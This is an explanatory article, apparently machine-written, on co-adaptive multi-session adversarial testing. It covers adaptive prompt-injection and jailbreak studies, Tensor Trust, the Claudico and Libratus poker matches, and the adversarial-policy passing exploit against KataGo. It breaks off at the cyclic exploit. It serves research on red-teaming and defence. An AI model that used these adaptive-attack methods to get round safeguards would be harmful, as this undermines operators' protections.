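# Co-adaptive multi-session contests for testing AI systems

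## What is a co-adaptive multi-session contest, and how does it differ from a one-shot test?

A co-adaptive multi-session contest tests an AI system by having attackers return to it over days or weeks and build on what they learned in earlier attempts. The system may change in the meantime, either because it learns from the attacks or because the people who run it repair it. "Co-adaptive" means that each side can change in response to the other. Most testing of AI systems is simpler. In a one-shot test, the attacks are prepared in advance or each is tried only once, and the system's answers don't affect what the tester does next.

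Multi-session contests are older than chatbots. Poker professionals played for weeks against Libratus, a program that fixed its weaknesses overnight, and researchers later found ways to beat Go programs stronger than any human. Computer-security teams have attacked one another's machines for points since long before either of these.

### Target, attacker, session

The target is the AI system under test. Papers on Go call it the victim, and many security papers call it the defender. An attacker is a person or program that tries to make the target fail. The operator runs the target and may repair it. A session is a continuous period of play or attack, after which either side may study the record and change its approach. A patch is a change to the target that removes a known weakness.

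The attackers do red-teaming, which the US standards institute NIST defines in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Some practitioners want the term to cover more. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects to treating the exercise as a hunt for clever ways to break a model, and argues that red teams should also examine how a company develops the product, what its incentives are and where people will use it. This criticism is fair, but a contest doesn't address it, because scoring requires an agreed definition of failure and nothing outside that definition counts.

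The usual score is the attack success rate, which some researchers compute over single attempts and others over whole series of attempts. This choice can change the figure tenfold, so readers need to know which was used to interpret a rate.

### A biased program

Two more terms, best response and exploitability, are easiest to explain with a game small enough to work out completely. Suppose a program plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, and never changes these percentages. A win adds one point and a loss subtracts one.

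An opponent who chooses at random breaks even against any program, so even a million rounds of random play would never expose the bias. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds, loses 30% and ties the rest, for an average gain of 0.10 per round. Always playing rock breaks even, and always playing scissors loses 0.10. Paper is therefore the best response, meaning the strategy that does best against this program. The program's exploitability is how much more it loses to its best response than perfect play would lose. Perfect play means choosing each move a third of the time, which loses nothing on average to any opponent, so the exploitability is 0.10 per round.

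Demonstrating the weakness takes many rounds. The squared result of a round averages 0.7, so the variance is 0.7 − 0.10² = 0.69 and the standard deviation is about 0.83. After *n* rounds, the standard error of the average gain is 0.83/√*n*. The expected gain of 0.10 equals two standard errors when *n* = 4 × 0.69/0.01 = 276. Even then, the attacker's observed average will fall short of two standard errors about half the time by chance. This attacker knew from the start to play paper, and one who had to discover that would need more rounds.

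*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) studied the same game with 43 hand-written bots, most of them from competitions held around 2000, in matches of 1,000 rounds. The bot that picks at random lost almost nothing to any other bot, but it also won nothing, even against the bot that always plays rock. The best all-round bot, Greenberg, gained about 288 points per match on average and lost no more than about four points per match to any other bot.

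They also measured each bot's exploitability in two ways. They took its worst result against the other bots on the list, then its worst result against new opponents trained specifically against it. On average, the listed bots exploited a bot about three quarters as much as the trained opponents did. Testing against a ready-made collection of opponents, even a varied one, therefore understates how badly a program can lose to someone who studies it.

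In a large game, nobody can compute exploitability exactly. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, explain that an exact best response requires searching the whole game tree, so they train an approximate one instead. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does the same against a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and treats the result as a lower bound, since a better exploiter might exist. Similarly, when a red team finds no weakness in a system, a better red team might still find one.

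### Four cases

Either side of a test may adapt or stay fixed, which gives four cases.

When neither side adapts, the test is a fixed list of checks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that operators turn every attack they discover into an automated check that each new release must pass. This takes little effort and catches old faults that return. But the list becomes less reliable over time, because later systems may have trained on it. For this reason, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, would count a test as leaked as soon as someone posts it online or sends it to a model.

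Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built 21 scenarios in which only the attacker adapts. The attacker keeps its earlier attempts and the replies to them, while the target starts each attempt from a blank conversation. In one scenario, the attacking language model tries to get a forged reviewer's score accepted for a scientific paper. Attackers succeeded on the first attempt in 0% to 1% of battles. With up to 15 attempts, they succeeded in 7.9% of battles against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

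More tries would raise the success rate even for an attacker that learned nothing, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three of the scenarios. With the same cap of 15 attempts, an attacker that could see its own history won 13 of 36 battles, while an attacker without that history won none. Three scenarios are a small sample, but it is hard to explain that gap by repeated tries alone.

Defences that do well against a fixed list of attacks often do badly in a contest where the attacker can adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. Some of the defences that did best against fixed templates let through up to 50% of attacks once the attacker could watch the outcomes and revise. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports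 a similar decline for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. A guard that had kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero failed in roughly one episode in three against an adaptive attacker.

The reverse case, where only the target adapts, is rarer. *Rapid Response* (2024) adapts a defence using a few observed jailbreaks, then tests it on more of the same kind and on unseen variants. The variants stand in for the attacker's next move, but no attacker studies the updated defence and tries again.

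In Tensor Trust, an online game, both sides adapt. Each player gives a language model instructions for guarding a virtual bank account, writes messages to get past other players' instructions, and can read every attack on their own account. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined all 563,349 attack records. After players changed a defence that had failed, attacks of the same family succeeded against them 22% of the time, down from 52%, while the success rate of those families against other players hardly changed. The two figures don't cover exactly the same breaches, but the fall is as large (54% to 24%) among breaches with attacks both before and after the change. Players also reused attacks they had read in their logs. Of the attacks that broke their own defence, they used 10% against another player within a week.

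*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) measured all four cases on one image classifier. The attack, HSJA, alters a picture step by step, using only the labels the classifier returns. The defence returns a false label for queries it flags as part of an attack. An episode allows up to 5,000 queries, and the attack succeeds if the altered picture is close enough to the original.

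| Who adapts | Plain example | HSJA success, share of 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | A list of old attacks, run before each release | 7% |
| Attacker only | An attacker with a memory against a target without one | 85% |
| Target only | A defence updated from a few observed jailbreaks | 0% |
| Both sides | Tensor Trust | 1% to 23% |

The last row has no single value because Tsingenopoulos and colleagues let both programs learn at once, under various training settings, and report the best outcome for the attack and the best for the defence.

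### What the designer decides

Saying that both sides adapt still leaves most of a contest open.

Designers first set the number and length of the sessions, usually according to their budget. Jain and colleagues stopped at 15 attempts to save compute, while the success rate was still climbing. Any figure from such a contest therefore applies only up to the point where the contest stopped.

Both the attacker's memory and the target's memory affect the outcome. When Jain and colleagues let the target keep the earlier exchanges, attackers using the same instructions won 17 of 54 battles instead of 31. Operators therefore shouldn't expect the same attackers to do equally well against a product that keeps past conversations and one that discards them.

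An attacker also gets feedback, which might be the target's full reply, a score, or just whether the attempt worked. An attacker can learn something even from a refusal, which is why the defence in *The Adaptive Arms Race* returns a plausible wrong label instead of an open rejection. The scoring rule also influences what attackers do. In Tensor Trust, an attack counted only if the model replied "access granted" and nothing more. Chen and colleagues looked at attacks where the reply began with those words but then continued. Most of these looked like successes to a reader, but players learned from the score and reused them about as rarely as plain failures.

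Attackers may work alone or share what they find. Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacking models and got 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker found, using three times as many battles. In Tensor Trust, texts that a player had first received from someone else succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts the player was the first to use. Part of that gap must come from selection, since players mostly passed on texts that had already worked.

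Last, the operator may or may not be allowed to patch, and the timing of patches is hard to set. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine a developer who updates its models every 24 hours to counter the latest jailbreaks. A red-teamer who finds a jailbreak that works on every request could get through the whole test list before the next update. A real wrongdoer, who has other work to do between questions, might benefit from only a few answers in that time. The paper therefore proposes patching every 24 hours or after a set number of successful requests, whichever comes first. That number is the most a real user could benefit from in a day.

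### When the program corrects itself

The rock-paper-scissors program now reviews the record after each session and reduces its bias. There are four sessions of equal length and two attackers. The quick attacker plays paper from the start. The slow attacker plays at random while watching during the first session, then switches to paper. The table gives the average gain per round over all four sessions.

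| What the program does between sessions | Quick attacker | Slow attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| Halves its remaining bias each time | 0.047 | 0.022 |
| Removes the whole bias after the first session | 0.025 | 0 |

The program starts out identical in all six cells, but its measured weakness ranges from 0.10 to zero depending on how fast each side adapts. The weakness also becomes harder to detect as the program corrects it. After the program halves its bias, the attacker needs about 1,090 rounds to reach two standard errors, and after a second halving, about 4,300. If the program overcorrects and plays paper 40% of the time, an attacker who switches to scissors gains 0.10 again, while one who sticks with paper gains nothing.

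In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) ran something close to a co-adaptive contest with language models, training an attacking model for 24 rounds. Over the last four rounds, 57% to 65% of attacks succeeded when the target also received regular updates, and 51% to 67% succeeded when the target stayed frozen. When the target received updates but the attacker learned at half speed, 25% to 35% succeeded. Slowing the attacker changed the success rate far more than updating the target did. However, each update was only about a dozen training steps, and Tava ran each arrangement only once, so the results are weak evidence of what a determined operator could do.

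### Testing a system and testing a process of repair

The exploitability of 0.10 is a property of the target, the 40/30/30 mix. Anyone who finds the best response to that mix can expect to gain that much, today or next year, so a second laboratory can check the figure. The other figures in the table depend on the program and its rule for correcting itself, the attacker and its speed, and the decision to stop after four sessions.

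A target that learns during a test is a borderline case. Many of the bots that Lanctot and colleagues studied learn during a match, yet each has an exploitability over the full 1,000 rounds, because its learning rule is fixed and every match starts it from the same state. If someone can reset both the target and its learning rule, the two together are a larger fixed target. A company's engineers can't be reset this way, since they remember earlier attacks and may later have better ideas.

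Results against a fixed defence cannot substitute for results against one that is still adapting, or vice versa. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained a defence, froze it, and then trained new attacks against it. The HSJA attack succeeded in 2% of episodes against the frozen defence, but in 23% at best against a defence that was still learning. For the BAGS attack, the corresponding figures were 30% and 5%.

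*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) expresses the distinction mathematically. Every fixed defence of a certain class may miss at least one attack, yet a sequence of repairs may eventually stop them all, because each repair changes the defence. This requires a finite set of attacks, each with a repair that arrives in finite time. If there are infinitely many attacks and each repair stops only one, some will always remain.

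*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes 117 rounds in which a defending AI agent changed a program's source code and an attacking agent then tried again. The attacker won 115. In one of those wins, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and found another way in. The rounds came from continuing sessions in which the attacker kept everything it had learned, so the 98% win rate can't be taken as the failure rate of such patches in general.

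Testing a fixed target suits questions about one version of a system, such as whether to release it, whether it is more robust than the last version, and whether a known attack still works. The answers apply only to that version. A test in which the operator can repair the target suits questions about the operator, such as how long a vulnerability stays open and whether attackers have to work harder each week. Clymer and colleagues need this second kind of test because their argument that a model is safe enough to deploy assumes that the developer will notice rising risk and reduce it within about a month. Testing a frozen model could not support that assumption. However, a low attack success rate is harder to interpret when the operator can make repairs, because it may result from a robust target, a quick operator or slow attackers. Telling these apart requires holding one side fixed for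 a while.

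## What did the long poker matches show?

Professional poker players faced a computer program in two matches at a Pittsburgh casino, in 2015 and 2017, each lasting weeks. The players analysed the program's play between sessions and came back with new ideas, and the program's strategy also changed during the match. The professionals won the first match and lost the second.

### The game

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is poker for two. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in stages: three, then one, then one more. The players bet before the first shared cards appear and again after each stage, which makes four rounds. At each turn a player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins. Before the deal, one player must bet the big blind and the other the small blind, which is half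 as much. They swap blinds after every hand.

In both matches the blinds were 100 and 50 chips, and both sides started every hand with 20,000 chips. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb/hand, so 1 mbb/hand was a tenth of a chip per hand. A player who always folded at once would lose 750 mbb/hand, the average of the two blinds.

"No-limit" means that a player can bet any number of chips up to their whole stack. This gives the game about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many for a program to prepare for each one. Programs of the period therefore computed a strategy for a smaller game with only a few bet sizes. They rounded the opponent's bets to one of those sizes, and the professionals tried to exploit this rounding.

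### Claudico

Claudico was a program from Carnegie Mellon University. Its predecessor, Tartanian7, had won the 2014 computer poker competition, beating every other program by a statistically significant margin. Between 24 April and 8 May 2015, Claudico played 20,000 hands against each of four leading specialists: Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk.

The humans finished 732,713 chips ahead, or about 92 mbb/hand. In the university's press release, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*, Spice and Watts (2015) called this a statistical tie because the lead fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. Li won 529,033 chips, while Les lost 80,482. Luck explains some of that difference, but a contest with only one of these players could have ended very differently.

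Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition*, explains how the rounding went wrong. He was one of Claudico's developers. Suppose the program has prepared for bets of size *A* and size *B*, measured as fractions of the pot, and the opponent bets an amount *x* between them. Claudico rounded the bet down to *A* with probability

(*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / ((*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*))

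and otherwise rounded it up to *B*. Say the opponent bets 100 chips into a pot of 500, and the nearest prepared sizes are no bet at all and a quarter of the pot. Then *x* is 0.2 and the probability is 1/6. One time in six, Claudico would respond as if the opponent had bet nothing.

The error then carried over into the rest of the hand. In one case Claudico had put in nearly 10,000 chips but was following a strategy meant for a hand in which it had put in about 7,000. It folded an ace and a four, although calling needed only a 25% chance of winning to be profitable and Claudico had about 33% against the opponent's pair of nines. In another hand, a player raised by slightly less than the smallest raise Claudico was prepared for. There was a 3% chance that the program would treat this raise as a call, and it did. Claudico later folded a strong hand after putting in three quarters of its chips.

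Such mistakes are rare in ordinary play, and the 2014 competition gave little warning of them because the other programs mostly played fixed strategies and didn't look for gaps. Ganzfried points out that these mistakes lose a lot of chips against people who know about them and try to cause them. Polk considered them Claudico's biggest weakness, but Ganzfried doesn't estimate how many of the 732,713 chips came from them.

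The match also includes an early example of a doubtful patch. Claudico sometimes made enormous bluffs, such as a bet of about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700 with a worthless hand when three of the shared cards were spades. Such a bluff works better if the bluffer holds a spade, because the opponent is then less likely to have the strong flush needed to call. Claudico's method for the last betting round put all worthless hands in one group, so it largely ignored whether it held a spade. Polk saw this as a significant weakness, and the developers, who had noticed it themselves, removed the very large bets partway through the match. Afterwards, Kim told Ganzfried that, by the players' own analysis, Claudico had been making a profit on those bets. The developers had found a real flaw in the reasoning behind the bets but had not measured its effect on Claudico's winnings, so they may have removed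 something that was helping them.

A supercomputer also kept refining Claudico's strategy throughout the event. Ganzfried doesn't describe anything that directed this work towards the bets the players were using, but Claudico's successor had a component for this.

### How Libratus closed its gaps

*Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes Libratus as a three-part program. The first part was a "blueprint", a strategy that a supercomputer calculated before the match for a simplified game. The simplification reduced the number of decision points from 10¹⁶¹ to about 10¹², according to a shorter paper, *Libratus* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017).

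The second part ran during play. From the third betting round onwards, Libratus stopped rounding and calculated a new response to the exact bet it faced. Brown and Sandholm tested this idea on a poker game small enough to compute exploitability. A program that rounded bets was exploitable for 1,465 mbb/hand, compared with 119 mbb/hand for one that calculated new responses.

In the first two rounds, Libratus usually still rounded. The third part, the self-improver, reduced the rounding errors in the first round. It followed a daily cycle:

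1. During the day, Libratus recorded the bet sizes that the four players used in the first betting round.
2. In the evening, it gave a score to each gap between neighbouring sizes in the blueprint. Every human bet that fell in a gap raised the score by its distance from the nearer of the two sizes.
3. It picked one new bet size in each of the two gaps with the highest scores. It also picked the players' most common bet size of the day.
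4. Overnight, the supercomputer calculated how to respond to these three bets.
5. In the morning, Libratus added the responses that had converged, meaning that the calculation had settled on a reasonably stable answer.

In an example with invented numbers, the blueprint covers bets of half the pot, the whole pot and twice the pot. The players bet 0.7 of the pot 100 times and 1.05 times the pot 300 times. Each 0.7 bet is 0.2 away from the nearest prepared size, so that gap scores 100 × 0.2 = 20. Each 1.05 bet is 0.05 away, so that gap scores 300 × 0.05 = 15. Libratus would repair the gap at 0.7 first, even though that bet is less common, because rounding distorts it more. It would place the new size at (*A* + *B* + 2*AB*)/(*A* + *B* + 2), which is about 0.71 when *A* is 0.5 and *B* is 1. Claudico's rounding rule would have rounded a bet of that size up or down with equal probability.

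When Libratus calculated a response to one of the two gap-filling bets, it included the opponent's option of choosing an ordinary bet size instead. Without that option, the response would have been designed for an opponent who makes the unusual bet with every kind of hand. By the end of the match, Libratus was playing roughly half of all hands with strategies from these repairs.

The response to the most common bet lacked that safeguard, so Libratus used this response only against a player who had bet that exact size the last eight times he bet in the same situation. Because the professionals changed their bet sizes almost every day to stop Libratus from preparing for them, this kind of repair mattered little.

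The self-improver was the closest Libratus came to exploiting its opponents. It used the players' bets but ignored the cards they had held, and Libratus kept no record of who bluffed too often or folded too easily. Brown and Sandholm chose this deliberately, because a program that changes its strategy to exploit an opponent's mistakes becomes exploitable itself. Filling a gap in Libratus's own strategy carries much less of this risk, and the repair also works against every future opponent.

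### Rules that favoured the players

Libratus played from 11 to 31 January 2017. Kim and Les returned, joined by Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay. After 120,000 hands in 20 days, Libratus had won by 147 mbb/hand, or about 1.76 million chips, a margin far too large to explain by luck.

Brown and Sandholm had set the rules to favour the humans, so that a win for the program would be convincing. The players decided how many days to play, at what times and with what breaks. Every evening they received records of all the day's hands, including the cards that Libratus had folded. They could analyse these with any software they liked and bring in outsiders to help, and they did both. They could also coordinate, and they divided up the search for weaknesses by trying different bet sizes. The organisers gave them programmable keys for betting unusual fractions of the pot. The players could draw conclusions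 from the timing of Libratus's actions, but Libratus did not use the timing of theirs.

The players chose to play on 20 consecutive days, which may have hurt them. Each played about 1,500 hands a day. At their average of around 20 seconds' thought per hand, that meant more than eight hours of thinking before the evening's analysis began. Brown and Sandholm think the schedule was still probably the players' best option because it left the program the least time for repairs. A slower schedule would have given both sides more time, and nobody knows which side would have used it better.

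The prize money gave the players little reason to help one another. In 2015 each player received $10,000, and the organisers divided another $60,000 in proportion to how far each finished ahead of the worst performer. The 2017 prizes followed the same principle, with $20,000 for each player and $120,000 to divide. In both years the total was the same whether the humans won or lost.

In 2015, for example, Kim's 70,491 chips earned him about $18,600 under the formula. If he had found a trick worth 100,000 chips, he would have received about $23,000 by keeping it to himself, but still $18,600 if he had shared it and all four players had gained 100,000 chips. Les, in last place, would have received $10,000 either way, since the extra chips would still have left him behind Kim.

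In 2017, sharing had another drawback. The self-improver added up the bets of all four players, so a bet size they all used would reach the top of the repair list sooner than one that a single player had found and kept private.

The players still exchanged notes and tips every day, according to Chou, who is quoted in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (Spice and Allen, 2017). The formula can't explain this, so they must have had another motive, perhaps professional pride or a private agreement to split the money. An organiser who wants attackers to cooperate shouldn't count on that happening again, and would do better to reward the team's total.

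### Did the weaknesses really disappear overnight?

Chou told Spice and Allen that "every time we find a weakness, it learns from us", and that the weakness was gone the next day. This fits what the self-improver did. If the players kept making an unusual opening bet because Libratus responded badly to it, the program could have a better response by morning.

But the self-improver can't account for everything Chou described. It handled about three bet sizes a night, all in the first betting round. If the players found a fault in how Libratus played the last round, the nightly cycle would not have repaired it.

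Some of the weaknesses the team thought it had found may never have existed. Luck could easily move the team's result in a single day by as much as the final winning margin, so a trick that seemed to work one day might fail the next with no change in the program. Libratus also varied its bet sizes by up to 8% from hand to hand in the later rounds, so players who had worked out a reply to one size would soon face another.

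After nine days and 49,240 hands, Libratus led by 459,154 chips, or about 93 mbb/hand. Based on the final result, it won about 184 mbb/hand over the remaining days. The increase could mean that Libratus was improving, but it could also be due to fatigue among the four players or to chance.

The match had no control that could tell these explanations apart. The organisers would have needed a copy of Libratus, frozen on the first day, to play some of the hands throughout the match without the players knowing which copy they faced. If a trick kept working against the frozen copy but stopped working against the repaired one, the repair would explain the change. If both copies did better in the second half, the players had probably got worse.

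Brown and Sandholm measured the other parts of Libratus separately against Baby Tartanian8, the previous champion program. The blueprint alone lost by 8 mbb/hand, which was within the margin of error, and the version that calculated new responses during play won by 63 mbb/hand. They give no comparable figure for the self-improver, and Baby Tartanian8 would have been a poor test of it because that program doesn't search for gaps in an opponent's strategy.

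The match is therefore good evidence that Libratus, with its repairs, could beat four coordinated experts over three weeks, but much weaker evidence that the repairs were the reason it won.

### Probing a program with another program

A match's score also depends on the attackers' skill. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) replaced the human attackers with a simple program, local best response, that estimates how exploitable a poker program is.

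Local best response can look up what the target would do with any private cards, an advantage that no human player had. At the start of a hand, it treats all of the target's possible holdings as equally likely. Each time the target acts, local best response checks how probable that action was with each holding and updates the odds. If the target raises mostly with strong cards, for example, a raise makes strong cards more likely.

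It then compares its options, assuming that after its next action nobody will bet again. Suppose the pot holds 1,000 chips and local best response has a 30% chance of winning. Checking (staying in without betting) is worth 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 chips. If it bets 1,000 instead, the target would fold 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time the target would call with its better hands, which cuts the chance of winning to 20%. The bet is then worth

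0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 2,000 − 0.8 × 1,000) = 440 chips,

so local best response bets. It plays many thousands of hands this way, and its average winnings are a lower bound on the target's exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling tested local best response on several leading programs, including the second- and third-placed entries in the 2016 computer competition. In matches among the top three entries, the margins had been less than 24 mbb/hand. Local best response won more than 3,000 mbb/hand from each competition program it faced, over four times what the program would have lost by folding every hand. In *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, Schmid (2021) compares these figures with those for DeepStack, which he helped develop. Like Libratus, DeepStack calculates new responses during play.

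| Target | Won by local best response, mbb/hand |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 3,763 |
| Act1 (2016) | 3,302 |
| A program that treats every hand of cards separately but knows few bet sizes | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −775 |

Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, yet local best response won more from Slumbot, so even the ranking didn't carry over.

Claudico belonged to the same family of programs as the first three in the table, but four professionals won only about 92 mbb/hand from it in two weeks. The comparison is imperfect because Lisý and Bowling didn't test Claudico, which handled the last betting round better than most of its relatives, and the professionals couldn't look inside it. Even so, the gap between their winnings and the table's figures is so large that they probably found only a small part of Claudico's weaknesses.

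The human players may also have missed the most profitable weakness. Local best response won 4,789 mbb/hand from Hyperborean using only bet sizes that Hyperborean's strategy already covered, so the losses came from the way the program grouped similar cards and treated them as identical, not from rounding bets. Lisý and Bowling conclude that this grouping did considerably more damage than the shortage of bet sizes. A human can see that a program reacts strangely to an odd bet, but it is much harder to notice the program wrongly playing two similar hands the same way.

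The result means much less when local best response fails to win. The fourth program in the table had only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and bet everything. When local best response used the same four, it lost 536 mbb/hand, although a full best response would have won 90. When local best response could choose from 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403. So DeepStack's good result shows that it resists this particular attacker, which looks only one action ahead. The later comparison in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) includes no such result for Libratus. The evidence of Libratus's strength in the full game is its record against Baby Tartanian8 and four human players.

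### Later matches

Other matches between people and poker programs gave the attackers less opportunity to find weaknesses. DeepStack played in November and December 2016, shortly before Libratus. Schmid reports that 33 professionals from 17 countries agreed to play 3,000 hands each over five weeks, with prizes for the top three, but only 11 finished. DeepStack won by 486 mbb/hand after an adjustment for luck. Brown and Sandholm point out that its opponents weren't specialists in the two-player game. The 3,000 hands were also only a tenth of what each professional played against Libratus.

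In 2019 Pluribus, another program by Brown and Sandholm, beat elite professionals in games with more than two players. Brown and colleagues then tested ReBeL, which learns by playing against itself, in 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, who had already faced two earlier generations of programs.

| Kim's opponent | Hands | Kim's result, mbb/hand |
|---|---|---|
| Claudico (2015) | 20,000 | +35 |
| Libratus (2017) | 30,000 | −29 |
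| ReBeL (2020) | 7,500 | −165 |

The trend is consistent with the programs getting better, but the individual results are uncertain. Kim's loss to Libratus could easily have been luck, so Kim, the best of the four attackers in 2017, may have been about as strong as the program. He played ReBeL alone and for a quarter as many hands. ReBeL used networks trained before the match and was not repaired overnight as Libratus was, so a program could beat a leading specialist without such repairs, at least over a short match.

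Professionals now also learn from such programs. Schmid describes how Polk used Supremus, a reimplementation of DeepStack, to help prepare for a 2021 match against another star, Daniel Negreanu, and won about $1.2 million. An attacker in a new contest could practice against a superhuman program, which nobody could do in 2015.

In 2025 and 2026, poker tests turned to language models. In PokerBattle, an online event in 2025, nine models played about 3,800 hands. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) tests each model over 5,000 hands against a strong poker program and treats every hand as independent. *PokerSkill* (2026) gives models a library of written poker advice and tests them against the same program. It also discards the conversation after each hand. These tests measure playing strength, and a model that noticed a weakness in the first hand would have no record of it in the second.

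*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) allowed some adaptation. Ten language models played one another for 900,000 hands in total, in blocks of 100. Within a block, each model could read the full history of earlier hands, including its opponent's cards, even when the opponent had folded. The instructions told models to play a balanced strategy by default and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits.

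GPT-5.2 did best, winning 466 mbb/hand and coming out ahead of all nine opponents. GPT-5 mini lost 949 mbb/hand, more than it would have lost by folding every hand. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, but it came third on average winnings because it won so much from the weakest ones.

These averages cover whole blocks, so they don't show whether the models played better in the hundredth hand than in the first. Comparing early and late hands would be a simple way to find out whether they learn about an opponent at all. We would still learn little about longer contests, because each model starts the next block with no memory of the last. Kim, by contrast, played 30,000 hands against Libratus and had 19 nights in between to think about them.

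## How were superhuman Go programs beaten, and did the patches hold?

Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, played five games against DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016, all within a week. He lost the first three, won the fourth and lost the fifth.

DeepMind probably left AlphaGo unchanged between its games against Lee, though the evidence is only indirect. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) treats the version that played Lee as one program with one strength rating, as does the DeepMind paper that supplied the rating. If AlphaGo didn't change, only Lee could adapt, and he had four short breaks between games to do it. His one win in five games doesn't show whether he had found a weakness he could use again, because it is consistent with a true winning chance anywhere from 0.5% to 72%.

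Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, a much stronger program, for far longer. David Wu released KataGo in 2019, and it was the strongest publicly available Go program when their work began.

### Training an attacker against a frozen program

In Go, two players, one with black stones and one with white, take turns either placing a stone on a grid of 19 by 19 points or passing. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A group with no liberties left comes off the board. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

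KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then tries possible continuations, and each one it adds is called a visit. Without any search, KataGo plays about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is superhuman at 128 visits per move, and at 4,096 it is far stronger than any person.

Programs like KataGo learn by self-play, playing huge numbers of games against themselves and training on the results. Wang and colleagues instead used a method they call victim-play, in which an attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to see how it would play, as anyone who downloads the program can, but it couldn't read the network's internal numbers.

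The attacker's search also used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary Go program assumes that its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and a move wins if KataGo ignores it but loses if KataGo answers correctly. An ordinary search assumes the correct answer and values the move at roughly 0. If KataGo's network gives an 80% chance that KataGo will ignore the move, the attacker's search values it at 0.8 and plays it.

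This prediction is exact only when KataGo plays without search. To predict a searching KataGo exactly, the attacker would have to run KataGo's whole search every time it simulated a reply, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. Wang and colleagues mostly used the prediction without search, and its errors lost the attacker some games. In four of ten losses they analysed, the attacker missed a winning capture, in some cases because it wrongly predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend.

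The attacker began with a random network, which would have lost every game against a full-strength KataGo and learned little. It therefore started against early, weak versions and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. After it reached the latest version, the researchers gave KataGo more visits per move.

Timbers and colleagues had independently developed almost the same method, the approximate best response mentioned earlier as a way to estimate exploitability. They used it against a copy of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, and won 90% of games when the target played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the target ranked somewhere between about 300th in the world and just below the top player, though they say it may have been superhuman. A clearly superhuman program might therefore still have been safe from this attack.

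### The passing exploit

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, a trick that hardly resembles normal Go. It surrounded one corner and scattered a few stones over the rest of the board. KataGo's network treated that larger area as its own territory and passed. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules in use, the scattered stones stopped KataGo from scoring the area, so the attacker's corner was enough to win.

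The attack worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move before passing, it predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, although it was one pass away from losing by 86. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Some critics replied that a human would also have passed, because human players agree at the end which stones are hopeless and remove them. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo had trained under the computer rules, that the match settings specified those rules, and that its features for human-style play had been switched off. The failure was therefore real, but it had little practical importance because a small amount of search prevented it. At 16 visits the attacker won only 8% of games, even when it could predict KataGo's replies exactly.

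The researchers then patched KataGo by forbidding it to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The passing attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patched program was only slightly weaker than the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both used 2,048 visits. But the patch created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whichever side moves first loses its stones, so a sensible player would pass, but the patched KataGo might be unable to.

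### The cyclic exploit

Wang and colleagues next ran the same training against the patched KataGo. The new attacker won 1,007 of 1,052 games, or 95.7%, at 4,096 visits per move.

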